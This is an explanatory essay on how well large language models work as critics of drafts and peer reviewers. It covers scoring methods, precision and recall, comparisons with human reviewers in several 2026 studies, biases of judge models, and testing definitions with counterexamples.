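# AI Systems as Critics of Drafts: Strengths and Weaknesses

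## What a critic of drafts does and how its criticisms are scored

A critic of drafts reads an unfinished piece of writing and reports what is wrong with it. The critic used to be a colleague, teacher or editor, but now it is often a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A researcher might upload a paper before sending it to a journal, or a student might paste in an essay, and ask for the weak points. According to the research survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), models began reading whole manuscripts and writing full reviews around 2023.

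The closest human practice is peer review, in which researchers read a paper in their own field and advise a journal or conference on whether to publish it. AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, used an AI reviewer on all 22,977 main-track submissions to its 2026 meeting (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*). Two associations of economists have announced that they will add reports from Refine.ink, a commercial review tool, to their journals' submission process (Litvak, 2026, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*). Most research on AI critics therefore concerns scientific papers, and Wu and colleagues note that most of the datasets come from machine learning and language processing. There is less evidence about essays and philosophical arguments.

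### What an author wants

Authors want a critic to find faults that are really in the draft, put the important ones first, give evidence for each and suggest how to fix it. Researchers who measure feedback have arrived at similar lists. *The Good, the Bad and the Constructive* (Sadallah, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2025) studies what makes a reviewer's comment useful to authors, and its dataset, *RevUtil*, covers four aspects: actionability, grounding and specificity, verifiability, and helpfulness. *GoodPoint* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses a list from education research, on which good feedback is specific, clear and actionable, accurate, essential and supportive. The "essential" criterion is easy to overlook, but if a critic gives a misplaced comma and a broken argument the same emphasis, the author has to work out which matters more.

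*RbtAct* (2026) rates how actionable advice is on a five-point scale. "Improve experiments" scores one, while advice scores five if it is a short plan that gives the steps, the place in the paper, the tests to run and the outcome that would settle the matter.

### How a language model produces criticism

A language model produces criticism the way it produces any other text. Its developers first train it on a large body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. Given a prompt (the user's instructions) and a draft, the model writes its reply one token at a time, predicting each from the prompt, the draft and the reply so far. Its training text presumably includes many reviews and rebuttals, so it has learned common objections, such as a small sample, an undefined term or a missing comparison.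 This process does not guarantee that a given objection fits the draft.

A critic asked for faults will also tend to report some, even when the draft has none. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained early OpenAI models to criticise summaries. Their critique task explicitly required the model to name a flaw even in a perfect answer. A separate score could then determine whether to ask for a critique at all.

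Critics differ in how they go through a draft and what else they can consult. The simplest method is to give the model the whole text in one prompt. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAIReview, an open-source tool that goes through a paper one passage at a time. It checks each passage against its neighbours and a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far, then merges duplicate comments at the end. Kim and colleagues gave their models access to the paper's figures, supplementary files and source code, a command line, and a web search that blocked the publisher's sites so that the models could not find the published version or its reviews.

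A model without web search has to take every fact outside the draft from its training. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an error checker built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. The checker correctly objected that a dataset described in a published paper as having 30 million pairs had about 0.3 million. It had no search tool, so the correct figure must have come from training, and if the recalled figure had been wrong, the objection would have looked just the same.

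### Scoring one criticism at a time

A review is a set of criticisms, and a criticism is one objection to one aspect of a draft. Two reviews can reach the same verdict without sharing any objections, so Kim and colleagues rate each criticism separately. To compare criticisms, they separate the target (the part of the draft at issue) from the complaint about it and from the evidence. If one reader says that Figure 2 lacks error bars and another says that its colour scheme is hard to read, their criticisms differ but have the same target.

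An invented draft will make the remaining terms concrete. A teacher writes an essay arguing that pupils' exam marks rose because their school moved the start of the day from eight o'clock to nine. The essay has five real faults:

- The introduction puts the rise in marks at 12%, the results table at 8%.
- The essay makes no comparison with schools that kept the old hours.
- "Late start" means nine o'clock in one section and any time after half past eight in another.
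- The essay credits longer sleep, but nobody measured how long the pupils slept.
- The exam board made the exam easier that same year, and the essay does not mention it.

A criticism is correct if the fault it names is really in the draft. "The essay never gives the number of pupils" may sound reasonable, but it is incorrect if the number is in a footnote. A criticism's significance is how much fixing the fault would improve the draft. The missing comparison is highly significant because the whole argument depends on it. The shifting sense of "late start" is also a real fault, but the author can fix it by changing a sentence. Kim and colleagues use three levels of significance, the lowest of which is for minor points that a reviewer should have left out.

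Severity is how serious the critic says a fault is, which may not match the fault's significance. A critic that calls the shifting definition "fatal to the argument" has made a correct criticism but given it the wrong severity. The author sees only the stated severity and has to work out the significance alone.

Evidence is whatever a critic offers to show that a fault exists, such as a quotation from the draft, a calculation or an outside source. For the two percentages, two short quotations are enough. When the complaint is that something is missing, there is nothing to quote, so the scoring rules in *Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation* (2026) exempt some of these complaints from the need for evidence. The rules also have a label for evidence that a critic has made up, such as a reference to content that isn't in the paper.

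Kim and colleagues have raters judge these qualities in a fixed order. The raters judge significance only for correct criticisms, and evidence only for correct criticisms that are at least marginally significant. This order makes sense, since raters can't judge the importance of a fault that doesn't exist. But it means that a critic's average significance covers only its correct criticisms, so a critic that is often wrong can still score well on that measure.

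### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a critic's criticisms that are good ones. Recall is the share of the draft's real faults that the critic finds.

precision = good criticisms ÷ all criticisms made

recall = real faults found ÷ all real faults in the draft

Suppose a model makes eight criticisms of the teacher's essay. Four identify different real faults: the conflicting percentages, the missing comparison, the shifting definition and the unmeasured sleep. The other four are wrong, including the complaint about the number of pupils and a claim that the table contains an arithmetical error. Precision is 4 ÷ 8, or 50%, and recall is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. Some studies combine the two into their harmonic mean, called F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or about 62% here. A reader can't tell from these numbers that the critic missed the easier exam, which may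 well be the worst of the five faults.

Precision and recall depend on what counts as a good criticism. The calculation above required only that a criticism be correct. If the fault must also be significant, the shifting definition no longer counts, either among the good criticisms or among the draft's faults, and the same eight criticisms have a precision of 3 ÷ 8 (37.5%) and a recall of 3 ÷ 4 (75%). Bianchi and colleagues count a flagged issue as good if it is an actual mistake, while the benchmark of Kim and colleagues also requires significance and sufficient evidence. Mun and colleagues count a criticism only if it matches one that several human reviewers raised and the authors accepted, so a true fault that only the model noticed lowers its precision. Precision figures from these three studies therefore cannot be compared directly.

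If two criticisms identify the same fault, both can count towards precision, but the fault counts only once towards recall. A critic can usually raise its recall by making more criticisms, but this often lowers its precision.

### Writing an objection and judging one

All eight criticisms of the essay could sound equally sensible. A model can write a plausible objection from what critics usually say about similar essays, but to judge whether the objection holds, it has to check this essay for the footnote, redo the sum and work out whether the argument depends on the point. Saunders and colleagues set these up as separate tasks. In one, the model received a question and an answer and wrote a critique. In the other, it also received the critique and judged whether it was valid and helpful.

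Judging a solution is supposed to be easier than producing one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the usual gap to search, because producing a solution means finding one among a vast number of candidates, while checking means testing a single candidate. A sudoku takes perhaps an hour to solve but only a minute to check. *The Future of Facts* (2026) draws a parallel with human memory, where recognising something is different from recalling it unaided.

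This reasoning applies to drafts only in part. A critic has to search for a true fault but can find a plausible one with hardly any searching, because almost every study could have had a larger sample or one more comparison. The check is also seldom exact. *Rubric Curriculum RL* concedes that where no mechanical test exists, a judgment of quality is approximate, and selecting by it improves results on average without guaranteeing any one of them. *The Future of Facts* also cites work in which models appeared to be better at generating than at verifying.

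*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of a wrong objection that can look good. The argument under attack tries to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". It does, but only in a report of what someone believes, which is a factual statement. The second premise makes the moral claim, because calling all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true endorses her moral ones. Three human raters gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1 for strength, while Claude Opus 4, an older Anthropic model, gave it 0.9.

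One remedy is a separate judging step. Bianchi and colleagues had one run of GPT-5 look for mistakes and another check each reported mistake and remove the false ones. A stricter remedy is to require that each criticism be testable. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim plus a "witness", meaning material that lets a checker test the claim, such as a counterexample, a failing test or an internal contradiction. The essay's two percentages are a witness, but a critic who says only that "the argument is unconvincing" has not provided one.

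### Four ways of measuring a critic

The list of five faults in the teacher's essay is complete only because the essay is made up. Nobody has a complete list for a real draft, so every method of measuring a critic has to work without one.

One method is to plant errors in an existing text and count how many the critic finds. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), "a 2.25× speed-up" becomes 2.5× in one place while the results still give 2.25×, and a method that performed comparably to earlier ones now surpasses them all. Litvak also deleted things, including a sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure. Nguyen and colleagues automated most of the work. A program picks out places where an error could go, a model writes the altered passage and an explanation of why it is wrong, and further checks discard changes that look like typos or are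 not errors. The critic gets credit only if its comment quotes the altered passage and a judge model (a language model that rates criticisms or reviews) classifies it as identifying the same error. Planted errors measure recall on known faults, but they cannot measure precision, because an objection to an untouched passage may be a false alarm or may identify a fault in the original text. They may also differ from the mistakes authors make, and Nguyen and colleagues worry that errors written by a model tend to be the kind that models detect.

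Criticisms can also be scored by experts in the field, who rate each one for correctness and significance. Precision can be calculated from these ratings. Ratings cannot reveal a fault that nobody raised. They are also expensive, and experts disagree, more about significance than about correctness in the study by Kim and colleagues. When the conclusion itself is in dispute, such as whether utilitarianism is true, Cooper and colleagues ask raters how central the point under attack is, how successfully the critique attacks it and whether the critique's own claims are correct. Raters don't have to settle the dispute to answer these questions, and people on both sides can often agree that an objection is serious.

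Judge models are much cheaper. In *PRISM* (2026), a model splits a review into single comments and scores each from 0 to 2 for actionability, specificity, justification, proposed solution and tone. The average is the review's constructiveness score. Judge models can compare thousands of reviews on stated criteria, but a high score does not establish that the criticisms are true. A polite, specific and well-argued objection to a nonexistent fault could score very well on those five criteria. Judge models are also biased. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) lists biases toward the judge's own output, longer answers and whichever answer comes first, and *LitReview Arena* (2026) suggests that its judge treated model-like fluency as quality. Asking one model to rate another's objections also relies on the ability that the Aunt Dahlia example puts in doubt, so researchers need to compare a sample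 of its ratings with those of experts.

The last way to score criticisms is by how authors respond to them. Mun and colleagues used authors' published replies to their reviewers, and counted a criticism as successful if the author agreed with it and promised a revision or future work. Nguyen and colleagues recorded votes on the comments of a public review tool and clicks on a "resolve" button, though users seem to have clicked it to dismiss comments as well as to mark them as dealt with. Authors' responses show whether a criticism was useful to them, but not whether it was correct. An author can dismiss a correct criticism or agree with a wrong one, and has a reason to agree when the reviewer helps decide whether the paper is accepted.

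## How AI criticisms compare with those of human experts

Two studies from 2026 compared AI critics with human experts on the same drafts and reached different conclusions about which make more mistakes. Kim and colleagues had scientists rate each criticism separately and found that a paper's best human reviewer was right more often than any of three AI models. King and Worthington (2026) found in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. The AI critics did well on overall quality in both studies.

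### Scientists' ratings of 2,960 criticisms

Kim and colleagues collected 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. The papers were in the physical sciences (38), biology (30) and health (14). For each paper they had the referees' published reports and the pre-review manuscript, so the AI models could read the same version as the referees. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all of which now have successors, each wrote one review per paper with at most five criticisms. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 human and AI criticisms of papers in their own subfields. Each scientist also picked the best and worst of a paper's human reviewers, who serve as benchmarks for the models.

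| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Good on all three counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

A criticism was good on all three counts if it was correct, reached the highest level of significance and came with enough evidence. The top-rated human was wrong in about one in 13 criticisms and GPT-5.2 in about one in seven, but the models' correct criticisms tended to matter more. For GPT-5.2 this more than made up for the extra errors, and it led the top-rated human by a margin that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.009). Claude and Gemini also led, but by margins small enough to be chance.

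The comparison is complicated by a limit of five criticisms on the AI models, while human reviewers had no limit and averaged 8.8 per review. Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a handicap for the models, but it may also have helped them by leading them to omit trivial criticisms. However, in a later automated test of GPT-5.4, raising the limit from five to fifteen barely changed its precision. The limit certainly reduced the number of good criticisms. Across all the ratings, the top-rated humans made 544 criticisms that were good on all three counts, about twice GPT-5.2's 259, but they also made three times as many that were not.

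This may be why the scientists' overall verdicts were less favourable to the models. They judged GPT-5.2's review to be at least as good as the top-rated human's in 48.6% of cases, compared with 32.1% for Claude and 30.3% for Gemini. Against the lowest-rated human, GPT-5.2 did at least as well in 73.4% of cases, Claude in 68.8% and Gemini in 59.6%. The top-rated human is a demanding standard because the scientists chose that reviewer from up to three after reading all the reviews, which an author who asks one colleague for comments cannot do.

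How far can the ratings be trusted? A second scientist rated 908 of the criticisms independently. The two agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, on evidence 88.0% and on significance only 59.9%. The high figures are less impressive than they look. Most criticisms were correct, so two people who usually answered "correct" would often agree by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

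kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For correctness, kappa was 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, a statistic that works better when answers are this lopsided, and it was 0.82.

This random disagreement mostly averages out over thousands of ratings, so it is unlikely to have created the gap between the models and the best humans, but a bias shared by the raters could have. The scientists seem to have known which reviews came from AI, since the questionnaire asked them which AI reviewers matched the human ones, and some may have read those reviews more sceptically or more leniently.

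### What the scientists praised and faulted

The scientists could also add comments. Kim and colleagues sorted the 392 that named a specific strength or weakness of the AI reviews into 16 kinds of weakness (260 comments) and six kinds of strength (132). The most common complaint, with 54 comments, was that a review treated something the field accepts as a fault. For example, GPT-5.2's review of a particle-physics paper called for details that such papers don't normally release. Another 46 comments were about demands that were too harsh or beyond the paper's scope, and 37 were about reviews that listed something as missing when the paper contained it. The scientists also complained that the three models' reviews repeated one another (28 comments) and that reviews were vague or wordy (24).

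Of the comments on strengths, 45 praised the models' scrutiny of statistics and methods, such as noticing that data points were not independent. Another 28 praised their reading of source code, 27 their technical depth in the paper's field, and 15 their detection of contradictions between sections. Scientists also complained that the models didn't know the field. Both judgments can be correct, because a model's criticism can reflect what a method requires in principle but miss what researchers in that field normally expect of one another.

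In one comment on source code, GPT-5.2 examined a paper that used neural networks to calculate wavefunctions, the mathematical descriptions of electrons in a solid. The main text multiplied two determinants, one for each direction of electron spin, but the algorithm printed in the same paper multiplied two identical determinants. GPT-5.2 found that the code could run with the two spins either separate or combined, so a reader couldn't tell which version the paper had used. None of the other reviewers, human or AI, checked this. The scientist who rated the criticism was impressed, and admitted to not reading code regularly because it takes too long.

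Since the comments were optional, these counts show what the scientists noticed and can't be read as error rates.

### AI reviews against paid reviewers

King and Worthington looked for the best human reviews they could find and took them from rapidPeer, a service from King's own institute at Harvard that pays outside experts to review a researcher's draft before it goes to a journal. Reviewers must read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice, and those who do well are likely to get more paid work. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high. The study covers all 124 eligible manuscripts submitted from 2019 to 2026 and their 134 human reviews.

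Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5) reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools (the "matched" condition), and once with web search and a purpose-written prompt (the "tuned" condition). *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the purpose-written prompt told Claude to put the two or three most important problems first and leave out pleasantries and padding. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared each AI review with the human one in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

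EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 chose the AI review over the human one in 132 of 134 pairs, and that in the other two its choice changed with the order of the reviews. 新智元 reports average scores of 8.7 out of 10 for the AI reviews and 6.0 for the human ones. The gap was widest on sources (9.55 against 4.73) and on figures and tables (7.57 against 2.95), which many human reviewers did not mention. Some of this advantage came from tools such as web search, without which Claude won only 62% of the comparisons on sources.

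Three former journal editors also judged ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews each, without having read the manuscripts or knowing who had written each one. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments.

To measure accuracy, King and Worthington split the matched AI reviews and the human reviews into separate claims about the manuscript and had a model check each claim against the text. A claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it, as when a reviewer complained that a paper had no robustness checks but its fifth section reported some. The model found an error in 57 of 1,039 checks on the AI reviews (5.5%) and 152 of 956 checks on the human reviews (15.9%). It found at least one error in 37.1% of the AI reviews and 64.2% of the human reviews.

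The checking model seems to have been reliable at this narrow task. 新智元 reports that a hand check of 90 of its verdicts confirmed 87 and found that the model had wrongly faulted Claude in the other three. The researchers also planted 258 sentences with their meaning reversed. The model caught them all and flagged none of 258 true sentences.

Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, reports other researchers' objections to the study: that almost all the papers were quantitative, that a language model drew up the dimensions on which the judge compared the reviews, and that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' fields. He nevertheless thinks models are excellent at reviewing papers and uses them on his own drafts. The objection about the editors seems the most serious, because someone who knows neither the manuscript nor the field has to judge a criticism largely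 by how convincing it sounds.

King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, adds that the results are about advice to authors and do not settle who should decide what a journal publishes.

### Whether judge models favour AI prose

GPT-5.5 gave most of the verdicts, so the result would mean little if GPT-5.5 simply favored Claude's writing style. King and Worthington considered two forms of this worry. Models can prefer text by other models, and they can give high overall scores to reviews that are fluent but generic or poorly tied to the manuscript. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) found evidence of the second problem in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*. They generated reviews with GPT-5, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL and had GPT-5 score them. Reviews could get high overall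 scores even when other measures showed generic criticism and uneven use of evidence from the paper.

King and Worthington tested whether GPT-5.5 favored AI style by having Claude rewrite all 134 human reviews in its own style without changing their points. The rewritten reviews still won no comparisons, and 新智元 reports that their average score fell from 5.93 to 5.87. Length did not explain the result either, since the AI review won all 44 comparisons between reviews of similar length. In a further 416 comparisons, Claude and GPT models took turns as reviewer and judge, and the AI reviews won more than 90% of the time whichever model was judging.

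GPT-5.5 first compared the AI and human reviews without seeing the manuscript. When the researchers later gave it the full text, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs, according to *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026).

These checks make it unlikely that wording or length decided the outcome, but the judge may still prefer the kinds of points that models make. Rewriting a human review doesn't change the points it makes, so it won't reveal whether GPT-5.5 overvalues, say, long chains of explicit reasoning about method. Swapping the judge helps only if Claude and GPT have different preferences.

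The human editors are a better safeguard here, although one figure about them is easy to misread. 新智元 emphasizes that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 more often (87%) than with one another (80%). But GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in every pair it decided, so an editor agreed with it simply by choosing the AI review. The 87% therefore appears to be the same 26 out of 30 expressed as a percentage, and it adds no evidence that GPT-5.5 is a good judge.

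Models can be better judges when the questions are narrow. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rate the 908 criticisms that two scientists had rated. Its ratings matched the scientists' 87.9% of the time on correctness, 56.7% on significance and 85.6% on evidence, all within about three points of the scientists' agreement with each other. The high figures for correctness and evidence are partly due to chance agreement, for the reason given earlier.

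The AI reviews did best with the judges who were furthest from the research. The judge model preferred them in nearly every pair, and former editors who had not read the papers preferred them in 87% of judgments. In the study by Kim and colleagues, scientists from the same subfield rated the best model's review at least as good as the top human's in about half of cases. The studies used different models and human reviewers, so this pattern is only suggestive, but we would expect it if specialists find flaws in some AI criticisms that other judges miss.

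### Why the error rates point in opposite directions

The main reason may be that the two studies counted different things as errors. Kim and colleagues asked specialists whether the main point of a criticism was right and clearly stated. They trace most of the incorrect AI criticisms to models not knowing a subfield's conventions, losing track of what a long paper contains, or exaggerating minor issues. King and Worthington's check could detect when a reviewer had lost track of the text but not when a reviewer made an unreasonable demand, because no sentence in a manuscript contradicts a request for data that nobody in the field would share. If models make unreasonable demands more often than human specialists do, this check misses the type of error that models are most prone to.

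The studies also used different human benchmarks. Kim and colleagues found the AI models less accurate than the best of up to three referees, but all three models had higher average correctness than the lowest-rated referee. King and Worthington usually had one carefully chosen, well-paid reviewer per paper, rather than picking the best of several afterwards.

Claude Opus 4.8 is also newer than the models Kim and colleagues tested, and it ran at its highest reasoning setting. This could explain part of the difference, but newer versions are not always better critics. On the automated benchmark Kim and colleagues built from their ratings, Claude Opus 4.7 had a precision of 71.5%, compared with 75.5% for the older Opus 4.5.

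The models in the study by Kim and colleagues had more to read than Claude Opus 4.8, which had only the manuscript. Of the papers in that study, 83% came with supplementary material and 74% with source code, and the median paper had 18 code files. When all this doesn't fit in a model's context window, the model summarises what it has read so far and may lose the detail that answers its objection. But long supplements can't explain every such error, since Claude Opus 4.5 once missed a correction that was in the paper's own methods section.

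Academic discipline probably matters as well. Kim and colleagues studied the natural and health sciences, where a subfield may have strict customs about what to share and how large a sample to use. The rapidPeer papers came largely from the social sciences. According to EconoTimes, King and Worthington accept that more evidence is needed before anyone applies their results elsewhere.

The checking model is less likely to have been lenient towards AI. A hand check of 90 of its nearly 2,000 verdicts found three mistakes, all of them against Claude, though the sample is small.

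Both results could be true if current models misread a manuscript less often than a typical human reviewer but more often misjudge what a field requires. Testing this would require specialists to rate each criticism in the rapidPeer reviews separately, which nobody has yet done.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey at the AAAI conference, which gave every main-track submission an AI review. The survey drew 5,834 responses from authors, reviewers and the people who supervise reviewers. Respondents preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey was optional, and it recorded impressions, so an error that nobody noticed would not have counted against either kind of review.

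### Conflicting results at medical journals

Smaller comparisons at medical journals also conflict. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok compared human and ChatGPT reviews of 119 manuscripts at *BMJ Open*. According to King and Worthington's summary, the human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points. Rajakumar and colleagues concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgment and awareness of context.

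AI reviews scored higher than human ones in *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, half of them accepted and half rejected. The study compared 41 reviews written by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with the journal's 77 human reviews. Two investigators first rewrote every review in a common format, removing bullet points, stock openings and other signs of AI writing. Two editors who did not know which reviews were AI-written then scored each one from 0 to 2 on seven qualities. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. The largest differences were in how specific and accurate the criticism was (1.90 against 1.44) and in how fairly it treated strengths and weaknesses (1.88 against 1.42).

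The two studies measured different things, which may explain much of the conflict. A review that makes a few specific, balanced and practical points can score close to full marks on the cardiology scale even if it covers less than a human review. The scale also left little room to distinguish between the best reviews. Zancanaro and colleagues did not measure how well their two editors agreed, and they acknowledge that the editors may still have recognised some of the AI reviews.

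The main measure was whether a reviewer's recommendation matched the journal's final decision. The AI reviews matched it for 67.5% of manuscripts, and the majority of human reviewers matched it for 71.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison probably favours the humans, because the journal's editors would normally have read the human reviews before deciding. It is also weak evidence of how good the criticisms were, since a reviewer can recommend rejection for a bad reason.

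Older models account for some of the negative findings. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, which concerns ophthalmology journals, concluded that AI should not be used for reviewing. It tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both long since superseded, which avoided making firm recommendations. But models from that period did not always do badly. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, which gives preliminary results from the medical journal *The BMJ*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues had an editor rate human reviews and reviews by five models, including GPT-4o. The AI reviews averaged 4.12 out of 5 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, against 2.70 for the human ones. The sample was tiny, at 35 reviews of five submissions, and the same editor rated them all.

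Recommendations vary far more between models than these averages suggest. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four current models review 200 articles already published in leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Three-quarters of the reviews recommended major revision or rejection, but the rate ranged from 17.5% to 100% across models. By contrast, Fichtl and colleagues found that models were more lenient than human reviewers on 50 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The human reviewers gave an average score of 4.3, while GPT-5 gave 6.8 and Llama and Qwen both gave 7.9. Only GPT-5's scores correlated usefully with the human scores (0.62). An author should therefore give little weight to an AI critic's overall verdict and look at its reasons.

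Hamroun also planted one serious flaw in the methods or statistics of each article. The models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of these flaws. Human referees also miss errors and weren't compared on this test, so the result doesn't show that they would have done better. But it does show a limit of judging which of two reviews is better, since the preferred review may still have missed the paper's worst fault.

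### What each kind of critic pays attention to

Even when human and AI reviews are about equally good, they tend to contain different kinds of criticism. In *Beyond Human-Likeness*, Yang, Thelwall and He (2026) compared human and AI reviews of submissions to ICLR 2025. They split the reviews into individual weaknesses and questions and classified each by its subject, its reasoning and the response it invited from the paper's authors. For example, they distinguished criticisms of facts and procedures from criticisms of a paper's assumptions, its contribution or its authors' awareness of its limits. In the teacher's essay on school hours, "how many pupils took part?" is a question about a fact, while "the essay treats a change in marks as proof of a change in learning" criticises an assumption.

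Human reviewers more often criticised how a paper framed its problem and contribution, and more often asked questions that suggested a revision. The models more often asked for explanations, connected several parts of a paper and set out their arguments explicitly. Yang and colleagues then tried a prompt that emphasised the concerns of expert reviewers, such as whether the problem was important and whether the evidence supported the claims. The prompt narrowed some differences but mainly made the models do more of what they already did.

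Fichtl and colleagues found that human reviewers attached a recommendation to 69% of the weaknesses they named, while models did so for 97% or more. This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding about revisions, but Yang and colleagues looked for guidance on revision in the reviewers' questions, not in the weaknesses. Humans more often recommended a clarification or a change of wording, while models more often recommended new experiments or analyses, which take the author much more work.

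Models also draw more of their criticisms from the appendix than human reviewers do. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Jiang, 2026) examined 2,000 papers from four conferences on machine learning and language processing. Recent GPT and Claude models drew about half or more of their criticisms from the appendix, compared with 8.4% for human reviewers. The models' criticisms from deep in the appendix concerned fine technical points that were not central to the paper.

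That is hard to reconcile with the high significance scores that scientists gave to AI criticisms in the study by Kim and colleagues. The instructions may explain part of the difference, since Kim and colleagues allowed only five criticisms and told the models to apply *Nature*'s review criteria. An appendix can also contain an important fault, such as an error in a proof that the main result depends on, and human reviewers who rarely look there will miss it.

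## Testing a definition with counterexamples

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates uses a single case to refute Cephalus's definition of justice as telling the truth and giving back what one has received. Suppose a friend lends you a weapon while he is in his right mind, then goes mad and asks for it back. Returning it would fit the definition but would not be just, and Cephalus agrees at once. His heir Polemarchus then proposes that justice means benefiting friends and harming enemies. Socrates replies that people misjudge one another, so someone's supposed enemies may be good people. Polemarchus therefore adds that a friend must really be good and not just seem so. Socrates then asks whether a just man would harm anyone, and Polemarchus gives up his definition. His addition had dealt with misjudgment but not with the definition's main fault, which was that it treated harming people as just.

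An author can ask a language model for counterexamples to a definition, and it will produce as many cases as the author wants, but some of them may not be real counterexamples.

### When a case counts against a definition

A definition of this type lists conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. A condition is necessary if everything the term applies to meets it. The conditions are jointly sufficient if the term applies to everything that meets them all.

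Suppose the teacher writing about school hours defines a late-starting school as one that has moved its first lesson to nine o'clock or later. This definition wrongly excludes a school that has always begun at half past nine, because it never moved its first lesson. It also wrongly includes a school that moved its first lesson to nine but holds a compulsory assembly at eight, since its pupils still get up as early as before.

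Judging a proposed counterexample therefore involves two questions: does the definition cover the case, and does the term really apply to it?

| | The term applies | The term does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| **The definition covers the case** | No counterexample | Wrongly included: the definition is too broad |
| **The definition does not cover it** | Wrongly excluded: the definition is too narrow | No counterexample |

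A critic can go wrong on either question, by misreading the definition or by misjudging the term.

*The Analysis of Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) recounts the best-known modern example of this method, the attempt to define knowledge. The traditional definition is justified true belief. In a case from the eighth-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara, thirsty travellers mistake a mirage for water, but when they reach the spot they happen to find water under a rock. Their belief was apparently justified, but it was true only by luck. One repair adds that the belief must not be inferred from a falsehood. But suppose a man sees a perfect robot dog in a field and believes there is a dog there, and a real dog is in the field, hidden from his view. He has arguably inferred nothing from a falsehood, yet his belief is also true only by luck. Philosophers have proposed many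 further repairs, and none has won wide acceptance, so a model that fails to reach a final definition has done no worse than they have.

These cases are imaginary, and whether they matter depends on what the definition is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes definitions that have no actual counterexamples from those that have no possible ones. A philosopher defining knowledge needs the second kind, but an economist defining "small firm" for a survey only has to classify firms that exist and can ignore a critic's imaginary ones.

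### Borderline cases and stipulated meanings

A counterexample is a case that the definition gets wrong. In a borderline case, usage doesn't settle whether the term applies, so the definition can't be wrong about it. Skillful Reasoning's *Definitions and Conceptual Analysis* gives the example of "youth", which ends at no precise age. If an author defines a youth as anyone under 25, a 24-year-old is a borderline case, whereas a 60-year-old would be a counterexample to any definition that included people of that age. The author may have chosen 25 deliberately, to make a vague word precise enough to use.

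Legal disputes often depend on borderline cases. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of whether an ambulance counts as a "vehicle" under an ordinance that bans vehicles from a park. Some American judges have asked chatbots for help with such questions, and Judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping". But *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models' answers to legal interpretation questions with those of ordinary people and found at most a moderate correlation. A model's claim that most people would call something a game or a vehicle therefore gives an author only weak evidence that they would.

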